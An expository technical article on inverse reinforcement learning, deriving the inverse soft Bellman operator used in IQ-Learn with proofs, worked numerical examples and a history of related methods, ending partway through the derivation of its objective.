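# The inverse soft Bellman operator: replacing the reward with a soft Q-function in inverse reinforcement learning

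## What does inverse reinforcement learning solve, and why is it slow?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task, looking for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour makes sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. For many tasks, though, nobody knows how to specify the reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images needs a complicated reward, and that people walk and drive easily but would struggle to write a reward for either. Some users, such as economists studying preferences, want the reward itself, while others want it only to train a machine to imitate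 the demonstrator.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods are slow because they have to solve a separate reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward before they can judge it. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) proposed searching over a kind of value function, the soft Q-function, and computing the reward from it with a map they call the inverse soft Bellman operator.

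### Decision processes, occupancy and entropy

A Markov decision process consists of states s, actions a, a distribution p_0(s) over starting states, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s', a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. The theorems below assume finitely many states and actions.

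The expert is the agent who produced the demonstrations, with policy π_E, and the learner is the policy π that the algorithm fits to them. To compare the two one needs a record of where each of them goes. The occupancy measure of π is

ρ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π), with t running from 0 to infinity.

If the episode ends with probability 1−γ after every step, ρ_π(s,a) is the probability that its last state-action pair is (s,a). The factor 1−γ makes the entries sum to 1, so E_ρπ[r], the expectation of r under ρ_π, is an average reward per step, equal to 1−γ times the usual discounted total. The expert's occupancy measure is ρ_E.

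Randomness in the policy needs a measure as well. The causal entropy of π is

H(π) = E_ρπ[−log π(a|s)],

the unpredictability of the next action, averaged over the states that the policy visits. It is 0 for a policy that never varies its choice and log|A| for one that picks uniformly among |A| actions. The word "causal" separates it from the Shannon entropy of the whole trajectory, which also includes the randomness of the transitions. As Gleave and Toyer explain, maximizing Shannon entropy creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them.

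Sources use different conventions, so a formula copied from one into another can easily be off by a factor of 1−γ. Here ρ always includes that factor and H is always an average over ρ, as in Garg and colleagues, but they also write E_π, without the ρ, for the unnormalized discounted sum. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use costs c = −r and omit the factor. Translating their objective into this notation means replacing c with −r and multiplying every term by 1−γ, including the regularizer that appears below.

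### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and the soft Q-function

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes E_ρπ[r] + H(π). The entropy term H(π) matters for IRL because human experts make mistakes. It makes the optimal policy give every action some probability, so a mistake can be modeled as an unlikely choice. Without this term, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and a model in which the expert follows that policy gives zero probability to any demonstration containing a mistake. H can be given a weight α, but Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that the reward can absorb it, since halving α has the same effect on the policy as doubling r. We use α = 1 from here on.

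For a fixed policy π, two functions describe the future. The soft Q-function is the expected discounted reward plus future entropy after taking action a in state s, and the soft value is the same quantity before the agent has chosen an action:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V^π(s')],

V^π(s) = E_{a∼π}[Q^π(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

V includes the entropy of the current choice of action, but Q leaves it out because Q takes that action as given. By construction, E_ρπ[r] + H(π) equals (1−γ)·E[V^π(s_0)], the average soft value of the starting state, normalized by the factor 1−γ.

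Now fix a state and the numbers Q(s,a), and ask for the best probabilities q(a) over actions, where "best" means the largest expected Q plus entropy. Define

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) and π_Q(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b).

The expression for V is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, and π_Q is the softmax policy. Since log π_Q(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), one line settles the question:

Σ_a q(a)·(Q(s,a) − log q(a)) = V(s) − Σ_a q(a)·log(q(a)/π_Q(a|s)).

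The sum subtracted on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to π_Q, which is never negative and is zero only when q = π_Q. So log-sum-exp is the maximum of expected Q plus entropy, and only the softmax policy attains it. Haarnoja and colleagues use this identity to show that replacing any policy with the softmax of its own soft Q-function never lowers the soft Q-value of any state-action pair. If this replacement cannot improve a policy, the policy is already the softmax of its own soft Q-function, which is the form of the optimal policy.

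In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) shows that the soft maximum V(s) is at least the largest Q(s,a) and exceeds it by at most log|A|. He also proves that the same choice probabilities arise in a model that econometricians call dynamic discrete choice. In that model, the agent always takes the best action after adding a random bonus to each one. The bonuses are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the agent sees them but the observer does not. The observer therefore cannot determine from recorded choices which model is correct.

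### Each reward has exactly one soft Q-function

At the optimum the value in the definition of Q is the log-sum-exp value, which gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[log Σ_a' exp Q(s',a')].

The unknown Q appears on both sides of the equation, so it is not obvious that a solution exists or is unique. B_r denotes the operation that takes any table of Q-values and returns the right-hand side. A solution is a table that B_r leaves unchanged.

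Take two tables Q₁ and Q₂, and let ε be the largest gap between them over all state-action pairs. Then Q₁ ≤ Q₂ + ε everywhere. Log-sum-exp never falls when its arguments rise, and raising all of them by ε raises the result by exactly ε. Hence V₁(s') ≤ V₂(s') + ε in every state, and the same argument with the tables swapped gives V₂(s') ≤ V₁(s') + ε. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and the rewards cancel when one table is subtracted from the other. What remains is the factor γ:

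max |B_r Q₁ − B_r Q₂| ≤ γ · max |Q₁ − Q₂|.

An operator with this property is a γ-contraction in the largest-error norm. If two tables a distance d apart both solved the equation, the inequality would give d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0. A solution exists because applying B_r repeatedly from any starting table produces changes that are each at most γ times the previous one, so the tables converge. This is a simple case of Banach's fixed-point theorem. Each reward therefore has exactly one soft Q-function. The proof has appeared several times. Bloem and Bambos gave a version for state values in 2014, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) adapts it to Q-values.

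The argument is simpler for a fixed policy π. The −log π terms cancel in the difference, leaving γ times an average of Q₁ − Q₂. So each pair of a reward and a policy also has exactly one Q^π.

The proof gives an algorithm, soft value iteration, which starts with any table of values and repeatedly applies B_r to the whole table. After k applications, the error is at most γ^k times the initial error.

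In a simple example, a process has one state and two actions, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, both leading back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. The soft Bellman equation reduces to V = 0.9·V + log(e + 1), so V ≈ 13.13, Q(A) ≈ 12.82 and Q(B) ≈ 11.82. The softmax policy picks A with probability 0.731. An agent that always took A would collect a discounted reward of 10. The optimal soft value is higher because it includes a bonus for unpredictability.

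### The objective: a maximum over rewards and a minimum over policies

IRL now has to go from behaviour back to r. In the form that Ho and Ermon gave it, translated into rewards and normalized occupancies, the problem is

max over r, min over π, of L(π,r) = E_ρE[r] − E_ρπ[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The first term is the expert's average reward, estimated from the demonstrations. The next two terms are the negative of the maximum-entropy objective, so minimizing over π means training the learner as well as possible on r. Maximizing over r then favours rewards on which the expert does well even compared with the strongest learner. The entropy term H also ensures that the inner problem has a single solution. Without it, all policies would be equally good on a constant reward, since they would all collect the same amount.

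The last term, ψ, is a convex penalty on the reward. If it is infinite outside some set of rewards, the search stays within that set. A milder penalty prevents overfitting. Suppose ψ is constant, and consider an action that appears in no demonstration, in a state that the learner can reach. Lowering its reward leaves the expert's term unchanged and always improves the objective through the learner's term, since a softmax policy takes every action with positive probability. The best reward for that action is therefore minus infinity. A quadratic penalty on every entry of r makes the best reward finite. Ho and Ermon make a similar point about behaviour: in a large environment, most state-action pairs are missing from any finite dataset, and exact matching would keep the learner from visiting any of them. The choice of ψ also determines which distance between ρ_π and ρ_E the procedure minimizes.

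Ho and Ermon's main technical result is that the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. This needs proof because the usual theorem requires L to be convex in the minimizing variable and concave in the maximizing one, and L is not convex in π. For example, suppose the agent must make the right choice in two successive states to reach a reward, and the policy does so with probability p in the first state and q in the second. The chance of reaching the reward is p·q, which is neither convex nor concave in the pair (p,q). Gleave and Toyer also note in their derivation that the problem over policies is not convex in general, and they then treat it by duality.

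Ho and Ermon get around it by a change of variables from the policy to its occupancy measure. The valid occupancy measures are the non-negative tables that satisfy one linear equation per state:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1−γ)·p_0(s) + γ·Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')·ρ(s',a').

In words, the weight on a state equals the weight that starts there plus the weight that flows in. These tables form a closed, bounded and convex set. Each table comes from a policy, given by π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/Σ_b ρ(s,b). This formula determines the policy only in states with positive weight, since elsewhere it is 0/0, but the policy's action probabilities in states it never reaches don't affect L.

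In the new variable the expected reward is linear. The causal entropy becomes −Σ ρ(s,a)·log(ρ(s,a)/Σ_b ρ(s,b)), and Ho and Ermon prove that this is strictly concave. L is then strictly convex in ρ. It is concave in r, being a linear function minus a convex one. Since the set of occupancy measures is also compact, the minimax theorem applies and

max over r, min over π, of L = min over π, max over r, of L.

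When both optima are attained, the solution is a saddle point, a pair (π, r) where changing either one alone cannot improve its objective. The left-hand side is the traditional IRL procedure, which finds a reward and then trains a policy on it. The right-hand side is an imitation problem, which looks for the policy whose occupancy is closest to the expert's. The equality means that both produce the same policy. If ψ is constant and an optimal reward exists, the policy's occupancy matches the expert's exactly, so ρ_π = ρ_E.

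The proof works for any closed convex set of rewards, because ψ can encode the set, although statements of the result usually assume an unrestricted class of rewards, as a recent restatement in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) does. The set of rewards that a given neural network can represent is generally not convex, and the theorem gives no guarantee for such a set.

### The nested loop

The order of the optimizations in the objective suggests an algorithm. Gleave and Toyer describe it for rewards with adjustable parameters. When the reward has a separate adjustable value for each state-action pair, the steps are as follows.

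1. Propose a reward r, for instance zero everywhere.
2. Solve the reinforcement learning problem for r, by soft value iteration to the fixed point Q, and take the softmax policy π_Q.
3. Compute the occupancy measure of π_Q and compare it with the expert's.
4. Raise r(s,a) where the expert goes more often than the learner, lower it where the learner goes more often, and return to step 2.

Step 4 updates the reward by gradient ascent. The derivative of the outer objective with respect to r(s,a) is ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a), minus the derivative of ψ. Changing r also changes the best policy, but because π already minimizes L, that change has no first-order effect on L. The formula is correct only at that minimum, so the loop solves step 2 to convergence before updating the reward.

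In the one-state example, where the inner problem is trivial, suppose the expert chooses A with probability 0.731. With ψ set to zero and a starting reward of r = (0, 0), the learner picks A half the time, so a step of size 1 moves the reward to about (0.23, −0.23). The next policy picks A with probability 0.61, and the one after that with probability 0.67. The loop converges to the reward (0.5, −0.5), which reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, although the expert's own reward was (1, 0).

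On a ten-by-ten grid with five actions (up, down, left, right, stay), solving for the soft Q-function takes about a thousand sweeps when γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, each solve starts from Q = 0, and the error must be at most 0.01. No soft Q-value can exceed 1 + 0.99·(1 + log 5)/0.01 ≈ 259, so the contraction bound guarantees this accuracy after 1,012 sweeps. The bound is nearly tight. Every soft Q-value is at least 0.99·log 5/0.01 ≈ 159, because the entropy of a uniformly random policy alone contributes that much. An initial error of at least that size in every entry shrinks by no more than the factor γ per sweep, so at least 963 sweeps are necessary, whatever the reward. With γ = 0.9, at least 70 sweeps are necessary and 75 are enough.

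Each sweep updates 500 entries, so one reward requires about half a million updates at γ = 0.99, and an outer loop of 200 iterations takes about a hundred million. Each iteration also requires additional computation in step 3 to propagate the policy forward through the grid.

Each solve can often stop early, because an error that is the same in every entry of Q cancels in the softmax, and so the policy is often accurate long before Q is. Each solve can also start from the previous Q. If no entry of the reward has moved by more than 0.01, the new soft Q-function lies within 0.01/(1−γ) = 1 of the old one, and 459 sweeps suffice instead of 1,012. Both methods reduce the computation only by a constant factor, and the loop remains nested.

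This computation is manageable for a small grid, since a laptop does a hundred million updates in moments, but it grows quickly with the number of state variables. According to Kang, a solve takes |S|·|A| operations per sweep, and the number of sweeps is proportional to log(1/error)/(1−γ). The operation count per sweep holds if each action leads to only a few possible next states. When a state consists of d continuous quantities, each cut into ten intervals, |S| is 10^d. Six joint angles of a robot arm therefore give a million states, even without their velocities. The sweeps also require the transition probabilities, and if these have to be estimated from data, their errors pass through the fixed-point computation into Q. Econometricians have known about this difficulty for decades, because Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm has the same structure, with a likelihood in the outer loop.

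In large environments, reinforcement learning on sampled experience replaces the sweeps and takes far more computation. Ho and Ermon avoid solving the inner problem completely by alternating small updates of the policy with small updates of a classifier that distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Even so, they report that their method needed about as many interactions with the environment as training the expert from the true reward. A nested loop that started afresh for each candidate reward would need roughly that many interactions every time. Alternating the updates also trains the policy and the classifier against each other, and Garg and colleagues describe such training as unstable and sensitive to small implementation details.

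Nearly all the computation in the inner loop goes into converting r to Q. Given Q, a softmax in each state produces the policy. If the outer search ran over Q instead of r, the sweeps would be unnecessary, provided that one could compute the reward corresponding to a given Q.

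## How does a soft Q-function determine exactly one reward?

The soft Bellman equation sets Q(s,a) equal to the reward r(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting that value from both sides gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s')].

The right-hand side contains only the table Q and the transition probabilities, so we can compute the reward directly, without searching for a fixed point. On the ten-by-ten grid, this takes about as much work as one sweep of soft value iteration, whereas computing Q from the reward takes about a thousand sweeps.

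The formula gives one reward for each table Q. A search over Q can replace a search over rewards only if each reward also comes from exactly one table, which makes the map from Q to rewards a bijection. If some rewards came from no table, the search could miss the right one.

### Two inverse operators

Garg and colleagues define the inverse soft Bellman operator for a fixed policy π as

(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V^π(s')], with V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·(Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)).

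T^πQ is the reward under which Q is the soft Q-function of π, however badly π performs on that reward. In their appendix they define another operator, which uses the log-sum-exp value and needs no policy as input:

(T*Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[log Σ_a' exp Q(s',a')].

T*Q is the reward under which Q solves the soft Bellman equation. Q is therefore the optimal soft Q-function for that reward, and the softmax policy π_Q is the optimal policy. We call T*Q the implied reward of Q and write it as r_Q.

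With π fixed, V^π in each state is a weighted average of Q-values plus a constant, the entropy of π in that state. T^π is therefore affine (a linear map plus a fixed table), so it maps the average of two Q-tables to the average of their rewards. T* does not, because log-sum-exp is curved. In a state with two actions, for example, log-sum-exp is 0.693 for the Q-values (0, 0) and 2.127 for (2, 0). These average to 1.410, but log-sum-exp of the averaged Q-values (1, 0) is 1.313.

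By the Kullback–Leibler identity for the softmax policy, V(s) exceeds V^π(s) by the divergence from π to π_Q in state s. Averaging over next states and multiplying by γ gives

(T^πQ)(s,a) − (T*Q)(s,a) = γ·E[KL(π(·|s') ‖ π_Q(·|s'))].

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero when π = π_Q. So T^πQ is at least as large as T*Q in every entry, and the two are equal when π = π_Q. This equality doesn't make T* affine, because π_Q depends on Q.

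For example, suppose a process has two states and γ = 0.9. In state 1 the agent can "stay", with Q = 1, or "go" to state 2, with Q = 2. State 2 is absorbing, and both of its actions have Q = 0. The log-sum-exp values are V(1) = log(e + e²) ≈ 2.313 and V(2) = log 2 ≈ 0.693.

| State and action | Next state | Q | 0.9·V(next state) | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 1 | 2.082 | −1.082 |
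| 1, go | 2 | 2 | 0.624 | 1.376 |
| 2, either action | 2 | 0 | 0.624 | −0.624 |

Staying has a Q-value of 1 but leads to a state whose discounted value is 2.08, so its reward must be 1 − 2.08 = −1.08. In state 2, choosing at random between two actions with equal Q-values gives an entropy bonus of log 2 per step, or 6.93 over the discounted future. The negative rewards there offset 6.24 of this bonus, leaving V(2) = 0.69.

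If π picks uniformly in both states, then V^π(1) = 1.5 + log 2 ≈ 2.193, and T^πQ assigns "stay" a reward of −0.974 instead of −1.082. The other rewards are the same because π_Q is also uniform in state 2. The same Q-table therefore gives different rewards under the two operators. It is the soft Q-function of the uniformly random policy if the reward for "stay" is −0.974, and the optimal soft Q-function if that reward is −1.082.

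### Why each operator has an inverse

For a fixed policy the proof is linear algebra. Let P^π be the matrix with one row and one column for each state-action pair, whose entry in row (s,a) and column (s',a') is P(s'|s,a)·π(a'|s'). Multiplying a table by P^π averages it over the next state and the next action. In this notation r = T^πQ reads r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π), and subtracting log π from both sides gives

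r − log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − log π).

It remains to invert I − γP^π. Multiplying out a finite sum of powers makes everything except the two ends cancel:

(I − γP^π)(I + γP^π + … + γ^n(P^π)^n) = I − γ^(n+1)(P^π)^(n+1).

The entries of (P^π)^(n+1) are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. The infinite sum Σ_t γ^t(P^π)^t, which mathematicians call a Neumann series, is therefore the inverse. Each reward has exactly one preimage,

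Q = log π + Σ_t γ^t(P^π)^t(r − log π).

At t = 0 the two log π terms cancel, leaving the soft Q-function of π written as a sum over time.

Garg and colleagues give this proof, but in a later lemma they write the vector form as r − log π = (I − P^π)Q, omitting the discount factor and the second log π. The printed matrix I − P^π has no inverse, because it sends every constant table to zero. The lemma still holds, since it uses only the fact that T^π is affine.

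The vector form also requires log π to be finite, which rules out policies that assign zero probability to an action. We can remove this restriction by writing T^πQ = (I − γP^π)Q − γh, where h(s,a) is the expected entropy of π in the next state. The entropy is finite for every policy, so T^π is a bijection for deterministic policies as well.

T* cannot be inverted with a matrix, but the equation T*Q = r is the soft Bellman equation for r with its terms rearranged. That equation has exactly one solution because B_r is a contraction. This gives a bijection between rewards and Q-tables, but not between rewards and policies, because many Q-tables share the same softmax policy.

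Soft value iteration recovers Q from the three rewards in the table above. Starting from Q = 0, the first sweep gives Q = 2 for "go" and leaves both actions in state 2 at 0. The entry for "stay" approaches 1 more gradually, with values of −0.458, 0.792, 0.953, 0.989 and 0.997 after one to five sweeps. Near the solution, its error shrinks by a factor of about 0.24 per sweep, compared with the guaranteed factor of 0.9. Only "stay" leads back to state 1, and π_Q chooses it with probability 0.269, so 0.9·0.269 of the error remains after each sweep. Convergence is this fast because the starting value of 0 is already correct in state 2. If every entry starts at 10 instead, the errors in state 2 shrink by a factor of exactly 0.9 per sweep, and it takes 66 sweeps to bring every entry within 0.01 of the solution.

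### What the proofs assume

Both proofs need γ < 1. Adding a constant c to every entry of Q adds (1−γ)·c to every entry of T*Q. At γ = 1 this change is zero, so infinitely many tables have the same implied reward. Other rewards have no corresponding table. In a process with one state and γ = 1, T*Q is Q − log Σ exp Q = log π_Q, so the exponentials of the rewards must sum to 1, and no table has (1, 0) as its implied reward.

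The contraction argument also requires bounded functions, a condition that matters only when there are infinitely many states, since a finite table of finite numbers is always bounded. For example, an endless corridor might have states 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a step forward as the only action and a reward of zero everywhere. Log-sum-exp over a single action is the Q-value itself, so the soft Bellman equation becomes Q(n) = γ·Q(n+1). Q = 0 solves this equation, but so does Q(n) = c·γ^(−n) for any c. At γ = 0.9, the nonzero solutions double in size about every seven steps. The contraction argument doesn't cover them because it relies on the largest gap between two tables, which is infinite here.

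The last assumption, made by Garg and colleagues, is that r and Q range over all real tables of size |S|·|A|. If a user allows only some rewards, T* still pairs each of them with one Q, but a convex set of rewards can correspond to a set of Q-tables that is not convex. For example, in the process with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the rewards that give action B zero form a straight line. Two of these rewards, (0, 0) and (2, 0), have soft Q-functions of about (6.24, 6.24) and (21.14, 19.14). The midpoint of those two tables implies the reward (1.09, 0.09), which is off the line. With T^π, the set of Q-tables would stay convex, because an affine bijection preserves convexity in both directions.

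### How errors pass between Q and r

In practice neither r nor Q is exact, so it matters how an error in one affects the other. For small changes the Jacobian of T*, its matrix of partial derivatives, answers the question. The derivative of log Σ_b exp Q(s',b) with respect to Q(s',a') is the softmax probability π_Q(a'|s'). Substituting this into the definition of T* gives the Jacobian

∂r/∂Q = I − γP^π, evaluated at π = π_Q.

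This is also the matrix of the affine operator T^π for the same policy. At a given Q, the two operators have the same value and slope.

The Jacobian shows that changing one Q-value changes only the rewards of that state-action pair and of the pairs that lead directly to its state. In the two-state example, raising Q for "go" by 0.1 raises the reward for "go" by 0.1, lowers the reward for "stay" by about 0.067, and leaves the rewards in state 2 unchanged.

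The inverse matrix, again given by the Neumann series, describes how Q changes with the reward. Its entry for (s,a) and (s',a') is the expected discounted number of times that an agent following π_Q takes action a' in state s' when it starts with a in s. A small increase in r(s',a') raises Q(s,a) by that number times the increase, so it affects every pair from which the agent can reach s' and take a'. If both rewards in state 2 rise by 0.1, the Q-values there rise by 1, the value of "go" by 0.9 and the value of "stay" by about 0.78.

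For changes of any size there are simple bounds. Let ‖·‖ be the largest absolute entry of a table, and let ΔQ and Δr be the differences between two Q-tables and between their implied rewards. By definition Δr = ΔQ − γ·E[ΔV], and the contraction proof showed that no entry of ΔV exceeds ‖ΔQ‖. The triangle inequality then gives

(1−γ)·‖ΔQ‖ ≤ ‖Δr‖ ≤ (1+γ)·‖ΔQ‖.

Neither bound can be improved in general. The lower bound holds with equality when the two Q-tables differ by a constant. The upper bound holds with equality in a process that alternates between two states with one action each, if the Q-values differ by +c in one state and −c in the other.

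At γ = 0.99 the factors are 0.01 and 1.99, so an error in the reward can produce an error a hundred times larger in Q. Suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms that it can never leave, and both choices have the same Q-value. If every reward for the first room, including the reward for choosing it, rises by 0.01, and every reward for the second falls by 0.01, then the first Q-value rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. Changing each reward by only 0.01 therefore raises the probability of choosing the first room from 0.5 to 0.88.

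A fitted soft Q-function can look accurate and still imply a poor reward, because the reward depends on small differences between large numbers. An absolute error at most roughly doubles in going from Q to r, but Q-values are much larger than rewards when γ is close to 1. On the grid, rewards between 0 and 1 gave soft Q-values between about 159 and 259, so a 1% error in a Q-value of 200 is an error of 2. If every entry is off by 2 in the same direction, the implied reward is off by only 0.02. If one entry is 2 too high and all the entries at the next state are 2 too low, the implied reward is off by almost four times the range of the true reward.

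The bounds also give a reading of soft value iteration that stops early. For any table Q and any target reward r,

T*Q − r = Q − B_r Q.

The right-hand side is the negative of the Bellman residual, which is the amount the next sweep would change the table. So a table that has not converged is still the exact optimal soft Q-function for a slightly different reward, and the residual measures the difference between the two rewards. In the two-state example, the table after four sweeps has Q = 0.989 for "stay". This table is the exact solution when staying earns −1.090 instead of −1.082.

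### Where the substitution came from

Control theorists used the same idea before machine learning researchers did. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, describe work in which an engineer, without using data, guesses a value function for a nonlinear system and then computes the cost function for which it is optimal. For many such systems, the continuous-time Bellman equation gives an explicit formula for that cost.

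Dvijotham and Todorov brought demonstrations into it. Their linearly-solvable processes have no separate actions. The agent chooses the distribution of its next state directly, and it pays a state cost q(x) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its chosen distribution and the passive dynamics p(x'|x), which describe how the system moves without control. If the process runs until it reaches a terminal state and V is the negative of the optimal cost, the Bellman equation rearranges to

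−q(x) = V(x) − log Σ_x' p(x'|x)·exp V(x').

The formula already contains the log-sum-exp, though it is weighted by p and taken over next states instead of actions. They fitted V to observed transitions by maximum likelihood, which is an unconstrained convex problem, and then computed q from the formula. They described this as the first inverse method that did not solve the forward problem.

They also fitted the cost q directly. With one free value per state, the two searches give identical results, but the search over q has to solve the forward problem at every step and took about 20 times as long on a grid world with obstacles. When they represented the unknown function as a weighted sum of features, the results generally differed, because if one function is linear in the features, the other is not.

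The grid world was an ordinary decision process that the method could only approximate. The recovered policy had a 6% higher cost than the optimal one on a grid of size 9 and a 0.3% higher cost on a grid of size 40. All the algorithms received the exact visitation frequencies, so the comparison didn't test how they perform on small datasets.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) raises two objections to fitting value functions. First, in continuous state spaces a value function may be harder to approximate than a reward. Second, a learned reward remains usable when the dynamics change, while a value function is specific to the dynamics under which it was fitted. The second objection applies equally to soft Q-functions, because T* depends on the transition probabilities. In the two-state example, if "go" led back to state 1, the same Q-table would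 imply a reward of −0.08 for "go" instead of 1.38.

A separate line of work started from classification. A classifier that predicts the expert's action usually scores each action and picks the one with the highest score, much as a greedy agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* presents an algorithm that builds on this resemblance and obtains a reward from a reversed Bellman equation. Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014), used the implied reward as a penalty while training the classifier. In *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they later called the map from Q-functions to rewards the inverse optimal Bellman operator and presented it as an explicit bijection between the solutions of the two problems.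 They inverted the ordinary Bellman equation, in which a state's value is its largest Q-value. The contraction proof works there too, because the maximum, like log-sum-exp, never differs between two Q-tables by more than the largest difference between their corresponding entries.

The version for a fixed policy came from off-policy estimation. DualDICE (Nachum et al., 2019) uses data collected by other policies to estimate how often a given policy would visit each state-action pair. It replaces an unknown function x, which is not a reward in this problem, with ν − γP^πν and searches over ν. ValueDICE (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2020) uses the same substitution in an imitation objective, where x is a reward up to its sign. Both methods invert a Bellman operator that has no entropy term.

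In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) assume that the expert chooses actions by a softmax over Q-values. These Q-values satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation, with a maximum instead of a soft maximum, as if the expert would act greedily from the next step on. They describe this as an approximation that maximizes entropy only locally. Under a softmax, the difference between two Q-values in a state equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the two actions. Substituting the Bellman equation for each Q-value gives a system of linear equations for the rewards in that state. If the process has terminal states and never returns to an earlier state, the algorithm works backwards from the end and solves each system once.

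Kalweit and colleagues say that this recovers the true reward in closed form. They prove that each system has a solution, but the solution is not unique. Each row of their matrix has a 1 on the diagonal and −1/(n−1) in the other n−1 places, so it sums to zero. Adding the same number to all the rewards in a state therefore gives another solution. Their equations determine Q(s,a) only as log π_E(a|s) plus an arbitrary constant for each state. The true reward is one of the solutions, but the equations don't determine which one.

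Garg and colleagues then inverted the soft Bellman operator itself, with the entropy term included, both for an arbitrary fixed policy and at the optimum. They credit Dvijotham and Todorov and the *Bridging the Gap* paper with similar inverse operators, so the change of variables was not new in 2021. The choice of next-state value does change the reward, as the two-state example shows when π is the softmax policy:

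| Value of the next state | Used by | Stay | Go | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Q-value | Piot and colleagues; Kalweit and colleagues | −0.80 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Average Q-value under π | DualDICE; ValueDICE | −0.56 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Average Q-value plus entropy, equal to log-sum-exp here | Garg and colleagues | −1.08 | 1.38 | −0.62 |

Only the rewards in the last row make the softmax policy optimal for the maximum-entropy objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) describes maximum-entropy IRL as fitting a reward and a soft value function that must together satisfy the soft Bellman equation. With T*, the reward is computed from Q, so the two satisfy the equation automatically.

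## How does the substitution remove the inner loop?

For every candidate reward, the nested loop solves for the best policy and propagates it forward. Writing the reward as a function of Q removes both steps. Garg and colleagues derive a single function of Q, J*, whose maximum solves the original problem. Evaluating J* requires only the expert's occupancy measure, the starting distribution, and the transition probabilities at the state-action pairs the expert visits.

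### Substituting for the reward

The problem is to maximize over r the minimum over π of

L(π,r) = E_ρE[r] − E_ρπ[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

For a fixed policy, T^π is a bijection, so each reward equals T^πQ for exactly one Q. Putting T^πQ in place of r gives

J(π,Q) = E_ρE[T^πQ] − E_ρπ[T^πQ] − H(π) − ψ(T^πQ).

For a fixed π, the substitution only relabels the reward, so the maximum of J(π,Q) over Q equals the maximum of L(π,r) over r. In L, with r held fixed, changing π affects only the learner's terms, E_ρπ[r] and H(π). In J, with Q held fixed, changing π also changes T^πQ, and therefore the reward that the expert collects.

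### The telescoping identity

The learner's terms still average over ρ_π, which one can find only by running the policy or propagating it through the transition probabilities. The following identity removes that average. For any valid occupancy measure μ and any function V of the state,

E_μ[V(s) − γ·V(s')] = (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)],

where s' is the state that follows s and a. The proof uses the linear equation that every occupancy measure satisfies:

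Σ_a μ(s,a) = (1−γ)·p_0(s) + γ·Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')·μ(s',a').

Multiplying both sides by V(s) and summing over s turns the left side into E_μ[V(s)] and the right side into (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)] + γ·E_μ[V(s')]. Moving the last term to the left gives the identity.

Garg and colleagues prove this by summing γ^t·(V(s_t) − γ·V(s_{t+1})) along a trajectory. The sum telescopes because the negative part of each term cancels the positive part of the next. After T steps it equals V(s_0) − γ^T·V(s_T), and if V is bounded, the second term vanishes as T grows, leaving only V(s_0). The cancellation works only because V doesn't depend on the action.

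In the two-state example, where V(1) = 2.313, V(2) = 0.693 and γ = 0.9, suppose the agent starts in state 1. If it always stays, the left side is 2.313 − 0.9·2.313 = 0.231. If it leaves at once, it has weight 0.1 on state 1 and 0.9 on state 2, and the left side is 0.1·(2.313 − 0.624) + 0.9·(0.693 − 0.624) = 0.231. Both results equal 0.1·V(1), even though the agent divides its time between the states differently in the two cases.

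For the learner, averaging Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the actions of π gives V^π(s). Hence

E_ρπ[T^πQ] + H(π) = E_ρπ[V^π(s) − γ·V^π(s')] = (1−γ)·E_p0[V^π(s_0)],

and the objective becomes

J(π,Q) = E_ρE[T^πQ] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V^π(s_0)] − ψ(T^πQ).

The objective no longer contains the learner's occupancy measure. It now depends on the policy only through V^π, evaluated at the starting states and at the states that follow the expert's actions.

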